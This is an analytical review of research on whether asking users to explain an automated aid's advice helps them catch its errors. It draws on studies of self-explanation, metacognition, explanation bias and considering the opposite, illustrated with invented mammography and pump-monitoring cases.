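The form of the prompt may also matter, but there is less evidence on this. Multiple-choice prompts, which a designer might prefer because picking an explanation from a menu is quick, had an average effect of 0.24, which could not be distinguished from zero. Fill-in-the-blank prompts had an effect of 0.90. Each figure is based on two studies, so neither helps much in choosing an interface.

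Other results suggest that adding prompts doesn't improve learning with every kind of material. The advantage was 0.79 when learners studied a text, 0.43 when they studied cases and 0.36 when they studied worked examples, though these differences too could be due to chance. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* found an average benefit of 0.48 from worked examples across 55 studies. The benefit was smaller in studies where the examples came with self-explanation prompts, though those studies may also have differed in other ways.

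Most of these results come from tests taken soon after the lesson. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* found much less evidence that the benefits last, or that they appear reliably in ordinary classrooms. Someone who works with an aid for years would need to remember its weaknesses for much longer than a typical experiment lasts.

### Explaining one's own errors

In most of this research, learners explained correct material. *Effects of Self-Explaining Feedback on Learning from Problem-Solving Errors* (Zhang and Fiorella, 2024) studied a situation closer to that of someone whose aid has failed. Students solved physics problems, received feedback on their errors, and in some conditions had to explain those errors to themselves.

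The first experiment, with 131 students, compared feedback designs, with and without prompts to explain. The design made no difference by itself. Explaining helped students correct their errors and solve similar new problems, but only with one of the designs. It did not help them with problems less like the originals.

In the second experiment, 110 students received no prompts, standard prompts to explain their errors, or scaffolded prompts that gave them more explicit support in explaining their errors. The students with scaffolded prompts wrote better explanations, corrected more errors and did better on similar new problems than either other group. Again there was no benefit on less similar problems. The students with standard prompts did not do significantly better than those with none.

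This result counts against the simplest form of the idea, an empty text box under the aid's recommendation. Feedback had told these students where they had gone wrong, which an aid's users usually aren't told. If a plain request for an explanation wasn't enough for them, it seems unlikely to be enough for users who must also work out whether there is an error at all. A group of this size can miss a small benefit, so the experiment doesn't show that plain prompts are useless. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* also favors more than a plain prompt, as it found larger immediate benefits when learners had help in giving good explanations.

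### Losing track of automated work

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, use a similar contrast between producing and receiving to explain why operators lose track of what an automated system is doing. Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people carry out a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions. When the system failed, people with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide for themselves. How much of that grasp people lost depended on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing of information. On this view, an operator who watches the system choose a route is like a student who reads "rapid–fast" instead of producing the second word.

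In this experiment, the people with more control took part in the decisions but did not explain them. The result supports leaving some of the decision to the operator. We can only infer that asking operators to explain the system's choices would also make them active again.

Rodriguez, Schaffer and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge Complacency and Decision Support Systems*, found that making users more active can reduce what they learn. In one experiment, 526 people looked for films with the help of a recommender system. In the other, 529 people played a game in which three diners each order either a cheap hot dog or an expensive lobster, then split the bill equally. A software adviser suggested what to order, and the best choice depended on how the other diners responded to earlier orders. Participants took a test on the subject before and after each experiment. One question on the film test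 asked which genre had the highest ratings, and one on the game test asked what to order if the other diners always reciprocate.

Rodriguez and colleagues varied whether the aid explained its recommendations, whether users could adjust it, and whether its recommendations contained random errors. They expected errors and user control to each increase learning. Instead, test scores changed less favourably when the aid had any one of the three features than when it had none. Control had the largest effect in both experiments, about half a standard deviation. The effect of supplied explanations was clear in the game but could have been due to chance in the film search. Across all conditions, scores fell from 45.0% to 42.5% in the film search and rose from 73.5% to 77.3% in the game. Because scores rose in the game, a less favourable change there may just mean that people learned less, although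 the researchers describe the features as leading to incorrect beliefs.

The effect of control probably comes from how users exercised it. People who could filter the film recommendations used the recommender more. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that a horror fan might then see mostly horror films and come to believe that horror is the most highly rated genre. Setting a filter is active, but unlike Chi's prompts, it does not require people to infer anything about the subject. To do better than a filter, a prompt to explain would presumably have to get users to make such inferences.

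The effect of errors shows that working with a faulty aid does not automatically teach people more about a subject. The researchers designed the errors in the game to be hard to notice, and the tests did not cover the aids' weaknesses, which users may have learned something about. Nobody in either experiment had to explain the recommendations.

### From a correct text to advice that may be wrong

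About a quarter of the explanations Chi's pupils gave were incorrect, but this did not seem to harm their learning. Chi and colleagues suggest that the pupils may have corrected their mistakes as they read on, because the textbook's sentences were always correct and a later one could contradict a mistake. One boy thought that blood flows from the lungs straight to the rest of the body. When he read that it returns from the lungs to the left atrium of the heart, he realised that it must go back through the heart first.

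People using an aid rarely get this kind of correction. Suppose the radiologist from the earlier example accepts category 4 for the fibroadenoma and explains that calcifications are suspicious. The next mammogram belongs to a different patient, so it won't contradict her. If the aid later puts a very similar mass in category 2, she may notice the inconsistency, but she still has to work out which recommendation was wrong. A biopsy could settle that question, but only after she has made her decision and if someone tells her the result.

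*Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* advises teachers to have learners explain correct information and explain why common misconceptions are wrong. Teachers can do this because they know which information is correct. An interface that shows live recommendations can't separate the correct ones from the incorrect ones, which is why a person is needed to catch the errors.

How much this matters depends on how reliable the aid is. If an aid is right 98% of the time, about two of every 100 recommendations are wrong, so a user who explains all 100 may learn a lot about mammograms but little about how the aid fails. A less reliable aid gives users more errors to learn from, but explaining the wrong recommendations may also make the errors harder to notice.

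For these reasons, the learning experiments support self-explanation more strongly as part of training than as a step in live use. In training, designers can choose past cases with known outcomes, tell users which recommendations were wrong, and ask them to explain why. Zhang and Fiorella's students did something similar, but they explained their own errors rather than an aid's. Given the result for scaffolded prompts, the training should probably ask for more than "Explain why the aid was wrong." For the fibroadenoma, it might ask which feature could have led the aid to category 4, which features point to a benign mass, and in what other cases the aid might make the same mistake. If the pattern from the physics problems carries over, users would get better at catching errors similar to those they have explained, but not new kinds.

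Live use also requires more prior knowledge. Chi's pupils could begin with little because the book supplied what they needed to know. The radiologist has to know already what coarse calcifications usually mean, and the inexperienced radiologists who most need help know the least about this.

The learning experiments tested what people knew about the circulation or physics, usually after they had finished explaining, rather than whether they could detect errors. A user of an aid has to accept or reject the advice immediately after explaining it. Better knowledge of mammograms should help a radiologist make that decision, but an advantage of 0.55 on a knowledge test cannot be converted into a change in H, F or d'.

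## Whether explaining shows people what they do not understand

Chi's pupils learned more when they explained, but that doesn't show they got better at recognizing what they didn't understand. A radiologist who can't connect the aid's category 4 rating to anything in the image has a reason to look again, but only if she notices that she can't make the connection.

### Predicting one's own test scores

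Readers are usually poor judges of what they have understood. When people rate their understanding of several texts and are then tested, their ratings correlate with their scores at only about 0.27. Griffin, Wiley and Thiede (2008) tested whether self-explanation makes these ratings more accurate.

In their second experiment, 94 psychology students read five texts on subjects such as volcanoes and ice ages. The first text was for practice. One group read each text once and another read it twice. A third group also read it twice, but the second time they tried to explain to themselves what each part meant and how it related to the rest. After each text, students rated their understanding from 1 to 7, then took a true-or-false test on what could be inferred from it. For each student, the researchers correlated the four ratings with the four test scores.

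The average correlation was 0.21 for reading once, 0.39 for reading twice and 0.63 for explaining. The advantage of explaining over rereading was statistically reliable. Explaining took about 14% longer than rereading, so the extra time may have contributed a little to this advantage.

The students who explained did not do reliably better on the tests, and their average confidence rating was about the same as everyone else's. But they more often gave higher ratings to the texts they had understood better, which is the kind of accuracy that matters for catching errors.

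Griffin and colleagues think explaining gives readers better cues about how well they understand a text. Readers who remember many details may conclude that they understood the text, but memory for details is a poor guide to whether they can draw inferences from it. When they try to explain the text, they find out whether its ideas fit together. The attempt may be enough even if the explanation is bad, which would account for better ratings without better test scores. It would also account for why rereading mainly helped weaker readers and people with less working memory, while explaining helped regardless of ability. However, the researchers did not observe which cues students used.

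The effect may extend beyond the laboratory. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Exploring Mediators and Moderators of Metacomprehension Accuracy* summarises a later project in real courses, which found that students' judgements of their understanding became more accurate when their reading assignments included self-explanation.

The ease of explaining an automated aid's advice could mislead people. If a radiologist immediately thinks of a reason for the advice, such as "calcifications can be suspicious", that ease may reassure them even when the advice is wrong.

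### Trying to explain how a zipper works

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) studied how well people thought they understood things overall. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they first taught participants to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

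People rated their own understanding lower after explaining than before. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Mills and Keil (2004) likewise write in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* that adults recognise the illusion by giving explanations.

People may also overestimate how well they understand an automated aid. According to *Knowing About Knowing*, an early study by Chromik and colleagues (2021) compared how well people thought they understood explanations of AI with how well they actually did, and found an illusion of explanatory depth. Self-explanation might correct this illusion, but the finding alone doesn't show that it does. The study also predates ChatGPT. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) predicts that such illusions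 will grow as people get information more easily from outside sources, including AI.

Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, report that people's ratings of their own understanding also drop after they explain an unrelated phenomenon. Explaining may therefore make people more modest in general without showing them what is wrong with their understanding of a particular thing. A radiologist who explained one recommendation and became less sure about all of them would be no better at picking out the wrong one.

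The other reason is that people may reinterpret the question. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) points out. Similarly, a radiologist who says she understands the aid may mean that she knows how to bring up its heatmap. If she then has to explain why it chose category 4, she may lower her rating because she now takes "understand" to mean something more demanding.

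### Judging oneself and judging the aid

An operator has to judge how good she is at the task and how good the aid is on the case in front of her. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, call these judgments self-monitoring and system-monitoring. A change in either one can alter her decision even if the other stays the same.

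Suppose a radiologist believes she judges 80% of masses like this one correctly and the aid judges 75% correctly. If they disagree, she has some reason to keep her own answer. If trying to explain the mass lowers her estimate of her own accuracy to 65%, she has reason to follow the aid instead, although she has learned nothing new about it. But if she also notices that the advice doesn't fit the mass's smooth margin, her estimate of the aid's accuracy on this case may fall below 65%, and then she should reject the advice.

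In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju tried to correct how people judge their own performance. They had 249 people answer four-option reasoning questions. Participants first answered each question alone, and could then change their answer after seeing advice from an AI that was right on four of every six questions. After six questions, they estimated how many of their final answers were correct.

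People who overestimated their score switched to the AI's answer in 32% of the cases where they first disagreed with it, compared with 53% for people who estimated accurately. The researchers conclude that overrating themselves leads people to rely too little on the AI. But the score participants estimated was their score after advice, so people who ignored good advice got fewer answers right and were more likely to count as having overestimated, whatever they thought of their own ability.

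About half the participants then received a tutorial on four more questions. It showed them the correct answers and, when they had chosen wrongly, explained why their choice was wrong. They did not have to explain anything themselves. The others answered the same four questions without feedback, and everyone finished with another six questions. The table shows how people who had misjudged their first score and received the tutorial did before and after it.

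| Measure | Underrated themselves (37 people): before → after | Overrated themselves (50 people): before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 73% → 55% | 46% → 51% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 47% → 48% | 31% → 36% |
| Switched to correct advice after a wrong first answer | 68% → 45% | 24% → 36% |
| Kept a correct first answer against wrong advice | 72% → 30% | 29% → 52% |

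After the tutorial, the average error in people's estimates of their own scores fell from 1.67 to 1.14 questions. People who had overrated themselves seemed to use the advice somewhat better, though none of their gains were statistically significant at the corrected threshold. People who had underrated themselves did much worse. They switched to the AI's answer about as often as before, but at the wrong times.

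He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have made the second group too confident, or put them off the AI. It could have done both, since the AI was wrong on two of the four tutorial questions, a worse record than in the rest of the experiment. People's ratings of trust in the AI hardly changed, but those ratings don't show how they judged it on a particular question.

Chance could also have produced much of this pattern. The researchers sorted people by the difference between their estimated and actual scores on just six questions, so people who got lucky on those questions were likely to end up among the underraters, and people who got unlucky among the overraters. Even without a tutorial, both groups would probably have moved back towards the average on the next six questions, an effect called regression to the mean. They ended up at 55% and 51%, close to the overall average of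 57%. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that regression to the mean also explains some of the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who lack a skill to overrate themselves at it, though researchers disagree about how much.

Across all participants, those who had the tutorial and those who didn't did not differ significantly in accuracy on the last six questions. He et al. think the tutorial's benefits for some people and harms for others may have cancelled out. Regression to the mean would also leave no overall difference. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing underraters who had the tutorial with underraters who did not, and doing the same for overraters.

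The researchers also found that people whose self-assessment fell tended to improve more, with a correlation of −0.77 among those who had overrated themselves. But they calculated self-assessment as the estimated score minus the actual score, so it would automatically fall for anyone whose score rose while their estimate stayed the same. Part of the negative correlation therefore comes from the calculation itself. The experiment gives reason to watch for harm to people who underrate themselves, but does not establish that correcting their self-assessment caused the harm.

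### Noticing the aid's influence

Users can also misjudge how much the aid has influenced them. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, studied this with 342 undergraduates, who each answered 24 multiple-choice questions on logic, data or the credibility of claims. Everyone first answered alone, and two of the three groups then consulted ChatGPT (GPT-5.4) before giving a final answer.

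Before finalising each answer, students in one of these groups also had to respond to reflection prompts by giving their own reason for the answer, identifying which part of ChatGPT's explanation was supported by evidence, and saying what would make them reject the recommendation. The first two prompts resemble those used for self-explanation, but the last explicitly encourages students to doubt the advice.

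| Outcome | No AI | ChatGPT | ChatGPT with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the final answer (0–100) | 68.4 | 76.1 | 72.3 |
| Correct final answers | 65.8% | 72.4% | 75.1% |
| Wrong advice accepted | – | 62.4% | 39.7% |
| Final answers matching ChatGPT's | – | 59% | 47% |

Students in the reflection group accepted wrong advice much less often, even though ChatGPT was right about equally often in both groups. But the reported figures can't all be correct. Without reflection, ChatGPT was wrong on about 34 of every 100 questions, and students followed it on 21 of those. If 59 answers matched ChatGPT's in total, only 38 of them matched correct advice. Even if students answered correctly all 13 times they rejected wrong advice, they would have only 51 correct answers, but Ren reports 72.4. The reflection group's figures likewise allow at most about 54 correct answers, but Ren reports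 75.1.

Ren says both groups accepted correct advice at similarly high rates but doesn't report those rates, so readers can't tell whether the groups differed in their ability to distinguish correct from incorrect advice or in their overall willingness to accept advice. The design also doesn't separate the effect of the prompts' content from the effect of pausing to answer them.

Ren asked students after each question how much the AI had influenced them. The correlation between these ratings and whether the final answer matched ChatGPT's was 0.24 without reflection and 0.51 with it. This suggests that students were more aware of the AI's influence when they reflected, but students can match the AI without being influenced by it. A student who had already chosen the same answer could truthfully report no influence, which would lower the correlation.

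Ren also concludes that students who did not reflect tended to underestimate their reliance. To compare reported and actual reliance, Ren converted both to standard scores across the two ChatGPT groups. This sets the average of each measure to zero, so the comparison can show that one group underestimated more than the other, but not that students underestimated their reliance overall. Because the groups were the same size, their average discrepancies should add up to zero, but Ren reports −0.22 and −0.02. The result is a reason to test reflection prompts again, but it is weak evidence about how aware students are of the AI's influence.

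### Checking or deferring

If explaining makes an operator less sure that she understands a case, she may go back to the evidence, which would help her catch errors. But she may also decide that the aid is more likely to be right than she is, which could make overreliance worse.

The experiments with AI mainly measured whether people deferred to it. He and colleagues counted switches to the AI's answer, and Ren recorded whether final answers matched ChatGPT's. Neither recorded whether anyone went back to the question or the evidence. Ren's students spent about 18 seconds longer on each question when they reflected, but the three reflection prompts could easily account for that time. They exchanged 2.41 turns with ChatGPT per question, compared with 2.34 without reflection, so there is little sign that they questioned it more.

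Genc and colleagues had 4,302 people label sentences from radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and also measured final answers. Explanations supplied by the AI improved accuracy on sentences that people found hard to label confidently, but had no clear benefit on the others. The confidence ratings came from a separate group who worked without the AI, so the result doesn't show whether doubting themselves made people examine the evidence or the explanation more closely.

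The evidence doesn't settle whether lower confidence makes people defer to the AI more or less. In He's experiment, the rate of switching to the AI's advice among people who had overrated themselves rose from 31% to 36% after the tutorial, a difference that could be due to chance. In Ren's experiment, the students who reflected were less confident in their final answers than the other ChatGPT users, but they followed wrong advice less often. Rejecting the advice may have lowered their confidence, since it is hard to feel certain after disagreeing with a system that has just given reasons for another answer.

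Researchers could measure checking directly by recording which readings users open, as Manzey and colleagues did. They would also need to ask users, before and after they explain the advice, how well they understand the case and how likely the advice is to be right. If users became less confident in their own understanding, opening more readings would show that explaining had led to checking, while accepting the advice without opening more would show that it had led to deference.

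Whether a prompt makes people doubt themselves or the aid matters most for those who already have little confidence in their own ability, such as the inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment. A prompt that only made them doubt themselves more would give them even less reason to reject wrong advice. They would need a prompt that made them doubt the aid when it was wrong.

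## When explaining makes errors harder to see

Asking people to explain an aid's advice could also make them less likely to doubt it when it is wrong. In research on explanation, people who explain things tend to look for a general rule, so they may overlook exceptions. They also tend to find a claim more believable once they have explained why it might be true.

### Looking for a general rule

Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013), in *The Hazards of Explanation*, had 240 people learn to sort ten invented vehicles into two categories, called Dax and Kez. Each vehicle had a unique colour and a feature that suited either a cold climate ("drives on glaciers") or a warm one ("used on safaris"). Its other features, such as the number of doors, did not help in sorting it.

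People read a description of a vehicle, chose its category, found out whether they were right and then studied the vehicle for seven seconds. During those seconds, one group explained aloud why the vehicle might belong to its category, while the other group said aloud whatever they were thinking. Everyone repeated the ten vehicles until they sorted all of them correctly or had done 15 rounds.

For half the people, the simple rule that a Dax is for cold climates and a Kez is for warm ones always worked. For the other half, the researchers swapped the climate features of two vehicles in each round, so the rule failed for two vehicles in ten. The colours were reliable for everyone, but people had to memorise them one by one.

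When the rule always worked, people who explained learned slightly faster, though the difference could be due to chance. When the rule had exceptions, explaining slowed their learning. Of those who explained, 52% never sorted all ten vehicles correctly, compared with 25% of those who just said what they were thinking.

After the learning rounds, the researchers showed people single features and asked which category each belonged to. Those who had explained made fewer mistakes with climate features and more with colours, whether or not the rule had exceptions. Explaining seems to have drawn their attention to features that might form a pattern and away from those unique to each vehicle. We don't know what explanations they gave, because a computer error destroyed nearly all the recordings.

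In a second experiment, 164 people learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Age and personality each predicted this, either perfectly or with two exceptions. This time the comparison group knew they would have to explain later but did not explain while learning. Explaining made no difference when the patterns were perfect. When the patterns had exceptions, people who explained made more errors, by about half a standard deviation. They did worse on the exceptions even in the fifth and final round, after seeing the right answers repeatedly. They also did slightly worse on the individuals who fitted both patterns, though that could be chance. The evidence that explaining did more harm on the exceptions than on the rest is borderline.

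In both experiments, the two groups studied the same material and had equal time for each item, which makes the comparison fairer than in many studies of self-explanation. Total study time still differed in the first experiment, because people who explained needed more rounds when the rule had exceptions. The researchers also deliberately created conditions in which explaining was likely to do harm, and they note that ignoring exceptions sometimes helps, for instance when the data are noisy but the underlying pattern is real.

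Nobody in these experiments received advice, so applying the findings to automated aids is an inference. If an aid is usually right, most of the advice a user explains will be correct. A user looking for a rule that covers all of it may settle on one that accounts for the correct advice and also seems to fit the errors. For example, a radiologist who explains many "suspicious" ratings might conclude that calcifications are a warning sign. They often are, but this rule leaves out the coarse, popcorn-like shape that marks the fibroadenoma as harmless.

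The comparison with radiology is imperfect. The experiments repeated the same ten vehicles, so people could memorize the exceptions, but a radiologist rarely sees the same mammogram twice. Explaining would do similar harm in a clinic only if it made radiologists less attentive to unusual details in new cases. The experiments make this plausible, but they tested only what people learned about cases they had already seen.

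The exceptions among the vehicles also changed at random from round to round, whereas an aid's errors often have a common cause. If an aid always overrates coarse calcifications, looking for patterns could help a user discover this, though the user would still need to learn which recommendations were wrong. Explaining may therefore help users find an aid's systematic faults but make its isolated errors harder to catch.

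Looking for a rule can also lead people to neglect evidence. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Kuhn and Katz (2009) in which students practised explaining causal claims. Afterwards, the students were more likely to defend such claims by describing how the cause might work, and they ignored data on whether cause and effect occurred together. An operator might similarly accept an aid's diagnosis because she can imagine how the fault would arise, without checking whether the readings support it.

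### Explaining a claim makes it seem more likely

Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz (1977) had people read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients, then explain why a particular event, such as a suicide or a contribution to the Peace Corps, might have happened later in the patient's life. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) reports that those who had explained an event thought it was more likely to happen, even though they knew it was hypothetical. Psychologists call this the explanation bias.

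The first of Hirt and Markman's own experiments indicates roughly how large the effect can be. They analysed data from 307 students who read about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter and saw how each had answered a test of risk preference. Each firefighter had given two risky and two cautious answers, so the evidence showed no connection between risk-taking and success. Some students then had to imagine that a connection existed and explain it. Finally, all the students estimated the real correlation.

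Students who had explained why risk-takers make better firefighters estimated a correlation of 0.65 between risk-taking and performance as a firefighter. Those who had explained why risk-takers make worse firefighters estimated −0.17, and those who had done arithmetic instead estimated 0.32. All three groups had read the same evidence, and none was significantly more confident than the others. A researcher who measured only confidence would have missed the effect of explaining on the students' beliefs.

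In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, a review of such experiments, Koehler (1991) argues that people who explain a claim temporarily assume it is true and then judge how well it accounts for the evidence. This assumption affects how they think about the problem, how they interpret evidence and what further information they look for. The claim comes to seem more plausible relative to the alternatives, which they never examine in the same way. On this account, people don't need to believe the claim at first, and any task that makes them treat it as true will have the same effect.

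Another possible reason is that people judge an event more likely when they find it easier to imagine. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested this idea before the 1976 US presidential election. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) report that people who imagined Gerald Ford winning thought a Ford victory more likely than did people who imagined Jimmy Carter winning. This result doesn't rule out Koehler's account, since imagining a victory also means briefly treating it as true.

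The difference could affect how well an operator checks an aid's advice. If explaining the advice only brings reasons for it to mind more easily, she may still interpret further readings fairly. If Koehler is right, she may open only the readings she expects to agree with the advice and interpret unclear ones in its favour, so extra checking would help her less.

An aid's recommendation may have some of this effect before anyone explains it. Koriat and colleagues note that naming an outcome makes people think it more likely, especially when they also have to imagine or explain it. A radiologist who reads "category 4" has already started to consider that category, and the prompt "Why did the aid recommend this?" could make it seem even more likely to her.

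The radiologist could answer that question by pointing to an error, such as "Because it mistook harmless calcifications for dangerous ones." But to give that answer, she must already suspect that the aid is wrong. If she doesn't, the natural way to answer is to assume that the mass belongs in category 4 and look for features that would put it there. An aid's own explanations could mislead her in a similar way, but here she finds the reasons herself.

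No one seems to have tested this with an aid's advice, and there are reasons to expect a smaller effect. Ross's participants could not find out what the patient would do, while a radiologist can look at the image again and may know from experience how often the aid is wrong. Still, the students in the firefighter experiment had all just read the evidence, which suggests that having it is not enough to prevent the effect.

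The effect can also last. Hirt and Markman cite a study by Anderson (1983) in which people were still more confident in a theory a week after explaining it. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) describe a related finding, that people may keep their impressions of their own or others' abilities even after learning that the evidence for them was worthless. If the same is true of advice, telling users afterwards that the aid was wrong may not fully undo the effect of explaining its advice. The radiologist may accept that this mass was benign and still believe the reason she wrote down, that calcifications like these are suspicious.

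### Explaining the opposite

Making people consider the opposite is the remedy psychologists have tested most directly. In *Considering the opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston compared it with asking people to be fair. One of their two experiments concerned evidence on whether the death penalty deters murder. In earlier work, people on both sides had become more extreme after reading evidence against their own view.

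According to Mind Hacks' *How to overcome bias* (2017), a blog post about the research, some participants were told to be as objective as possible, like a judge or juror. Others were given a question to ask themselves at each step, with no mention of fairness. Considering the opposite reduced bias more than trying to be fair did. Lord and colleagues found the same in their other experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. This suggests that "Please consider the aid's advice carefully" would be a weak prompt, because it gives users a goal without telling them how to reach it.

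In the firefighter experiment, some students explained one relationship and then a different one. Their average estimates of the correlation were between 0.26 and 0.33, close to the 0.32 of students who had explained nothing. It made no difference which two relationships they explained or in what order. The second explanation seems to have removed the effect of the first.

But it did no more than that. The evidence the students had read showed no correlation, yet after two explanations they still estimated one of about 0.3, just like students who had spent the time on arithmetic. They may have had other grounds for believing that firefighters need to take risks. If the same applies to an automated aid, users who explain why its advice is right and then why it might be wrong could spend much longer on the case and still judge the advice no better than users who explain nothing.

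Hirt and Markman's third experiment shows when a second explanation fails. In 1993 they asked 115 baseball fans how likely the Montreal Expos were to win their seven-team division. Some fans first explained how the Expos could win, and some of these then explained how another team could win.

| What the fans explained | Average estimate that the Expos would win |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
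| An Expos win, then a Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by a team they chose | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Marlins win | 64% |

The Florida Marlins were a new team that hardly anyone expected to do well. Explaining how they could win did little or nothing to reduce belief in the Expos, while explaining a win by a more plausible team removed the whole effect. Each group had only about 20 fans, but the differences are large.

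Fans who explained a plausible alternative also gave more thought to a team they had not necessarily explained. On average, they predicted that the Philadelphia Phillies, who were leading the division at the time, would finish second, while fans who had explained only the Expos, or the Expos and the Marlins, predicted third. Hirt and Markman think that finding one good alternative makes people realise the outcome is less predictable than they had thought, so they consider other alternatives too.

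Asking people to explain how an aid could be wrong may not help when the aid is reliable. Someone whose aid has been right in the last 500 cases may find an error implausible. If she tries to explain how one could happen and can't think of anything convincing, she may remain just as sure of the advice as before. The prompt would then fail with the aids whose errors people are least prepared for. Naming a specific, familiar fault might work better than a general request to imagine that the aid is wrong.

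People who knew more about the sport were less influenced by their own explanations. Among fans who had explained only an Expos win, those who knew more about baseball tended to give lower estimates, with a correlation of −0.41. Hirt and Markman's second experiment, on a match between two invented high school football teams, found the same effect among students who knew more about football. The inexperienced radiologists who relied most on the aid in the mammography experiment may therefore also be the most easily persuaded by their own explanations.

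The football experiment also suggests that the second explanation doesn't have to favour the other side. Students who explained both a narrow and a convincing win by the same team made predictions similar to those of students who had explained nothing, although they still remembered more of the facts that favoured that team. Relying on this surprising result when designing an interface would be risky, because an operator who explains why a machine is in perfect condition and then why it is in fairly good condition has still not considered a fault.

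The evidence closest to the case of an aid's advice comes from research on anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to be drawn towards a number they have just seen. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer had experts in a real-world setting list arguments against a value they had been given, which reduced its influence on their estimates. Like an aid's users, these experts had to judge a suggestion that came from someone or something else. But reducing a suggestion's influence helps only when the suggestion is wrong, and an aid's suggestions are usually right.

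### One odd reading and three prompts

Take another invented case. An operator is looking after a pump with sensors for vibration, flow, pressure and bearing temperature. Three of the readings are normal, but the bearing is 15 degrees hotter than usual. The aid's advice is "No fault". It has been a hot week, which could account for the temperature, but the bearing could also be running out of grease. Here is how the operator might respond to three different prompts:

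- "Why is the advice right?" *Vibration, flow and pressure are all normal. The bearing is only hot because of the weather.*
- "Why might the advice be wrong?" *The bearing could be short of grease. That might heat it up before it starts to vibrate.*
- "What would you see if the advice were wrong?" *The pump next to this one is doing the same work in the same heat. If this bearing is short of grease, it should be hotter than the other one. If it's just the weather, they should be about the same.*

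In the first answer, the operator explains away the only reading that doesn't fit. She may have applied a rule that has worked many times before, that one warm reading means nothing if everything else is normal. After writing the explanation, she may also be surer of the advice than when she first saw the temperature.

The second answer leads her to consider a fault again, and a specific one that she finds plausible. But she could write the same thing about a healthy pump on a hot day. Shutting down every pump for which she could think of a possible fault would only shift her response bias, so she would catch more of the aid's errors but also stop many working pumps.

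The third answer gives her something to check. It follows a method of thinking of plausible alternatives, then gathering data that can distinguish between them. Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues (1998) call this strong inference, a term associated with the scientist John Platt. Suppose that when a pump has one hot bearing and the aid says "No fault", there is a fault 10% of the time. The table uses invented figures to show how much each observation should change the operator's mind.

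| What the operator sees | How often, if there is a fault | How often, if there is no fault | Chance of a fault after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal vibration | 80% | 95% | 9% |
| This bearing is hotter than the other pump's | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Both bearings are about equally hot | 10% | 90% | 1% |

Among 1,000 such pumps, 100 would have a fault, and 80 of those would vibrate normally. The other 900 would have no fault, and 855 of those would vibrate normally. So 80 of the 935 pumps with normal vibration would have a fault, which gives the first result of about 9%.

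Normal vibration barely changes the chance of a fault, because it fits a shortage of grease almost as well as it fits the aid's advice. An operator who assumes the advice is right and asks only how well it fits the evidence, as in Koehler's account, won't notice this. She will see only that the reading fits the advice very well, which looks like a good reason to accept it. To see how weak this evidence is, she also has to ask what she would expect to see if the advice were wrong.

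Comparing the two pumps is much more informative, and the result can support or contradict the aid's advice. If both bearings are equally hot, she has a good reason to accept the advice. If hers is hotter, the chance of a fault is high enough to justify an inspection. The third prompt is therefore more likely than the other two to improve sensitivity.

The third prompt also requires more from her. She has to think of a particular fault before she can say what it would look like, so she needs a good answer to the second prompt first. She also needs to know how bearings fail, have access to the other pump's readings and look at them. If she writes down a good test but accepts the advice without running the test, the prompt hasn't helped. An interface could ask her to enter the other pump's temperature, but any benefit might then come mainly from the check rather than from explaining. No experiment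 seems to have compared these three prompts among people using an aid.

### Which errors to expect

If looking for a general rule is the problem, users should mainly miss wrong advice on cases that look typical except for one unusual detail, such as the hot bearing. They should miss more of these errors as they explain more cases and become attached to a rule. If they learn which advice was wrong, they should get better at catching errors that share a cause, but they may also apply what they have learned too widely. A radiologist who discovers that the aid overrates coarse calcifications might start to wrongly reject its advice on other calcifications that really are suspicious.

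If explaining why advice is right makes it seem more likely to be correct, users should accept more of the advice they explain, whether it is right or wrong. The effect should appear from the first case and be stronger in people who know less about the task. Asking why the advice might be wrong should reduce the effect, but only when users can think of a plausible error.

Overall accuracy could easily hide this second pattern. Without explaining, the invented user in the signal detection example caught 12 errors, rejected 8 correct recommendations and made 164 correct decisions. Suppose that explaining why the advice is right leaves the user's sensitivity unchanged at 1.12 but makes them more reluctant to reject advice, so that c rises from 1.08 to 1.38. The user then catches 8 errors and rejects 4 correct recommendations. They still make 164 correct decisions, but they miss 32 of the aid's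 errors instead of 28.

The effect on sensitivity is harder to predict. If users also interpret the evidence in a way that favours the advice, as Koehler's account implies, wrong advice may look almost as convincing as correct advice, and sensitivity would fall too.

To distinguish the two mechanisms, researchers could give an aid some errors with a common cause and some isolated ones, and ask users either to explain why the advice is right or to think aloud. If explaining increased acceptance of all kinds of advice from the first few cases, that would suggest it had made the advice more believable. If explaining gradually made users worse at catching the isolated errors but not the others, the search for a general rule would be the more likely cause.

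## Making operators answerable for decisions taken with an aid

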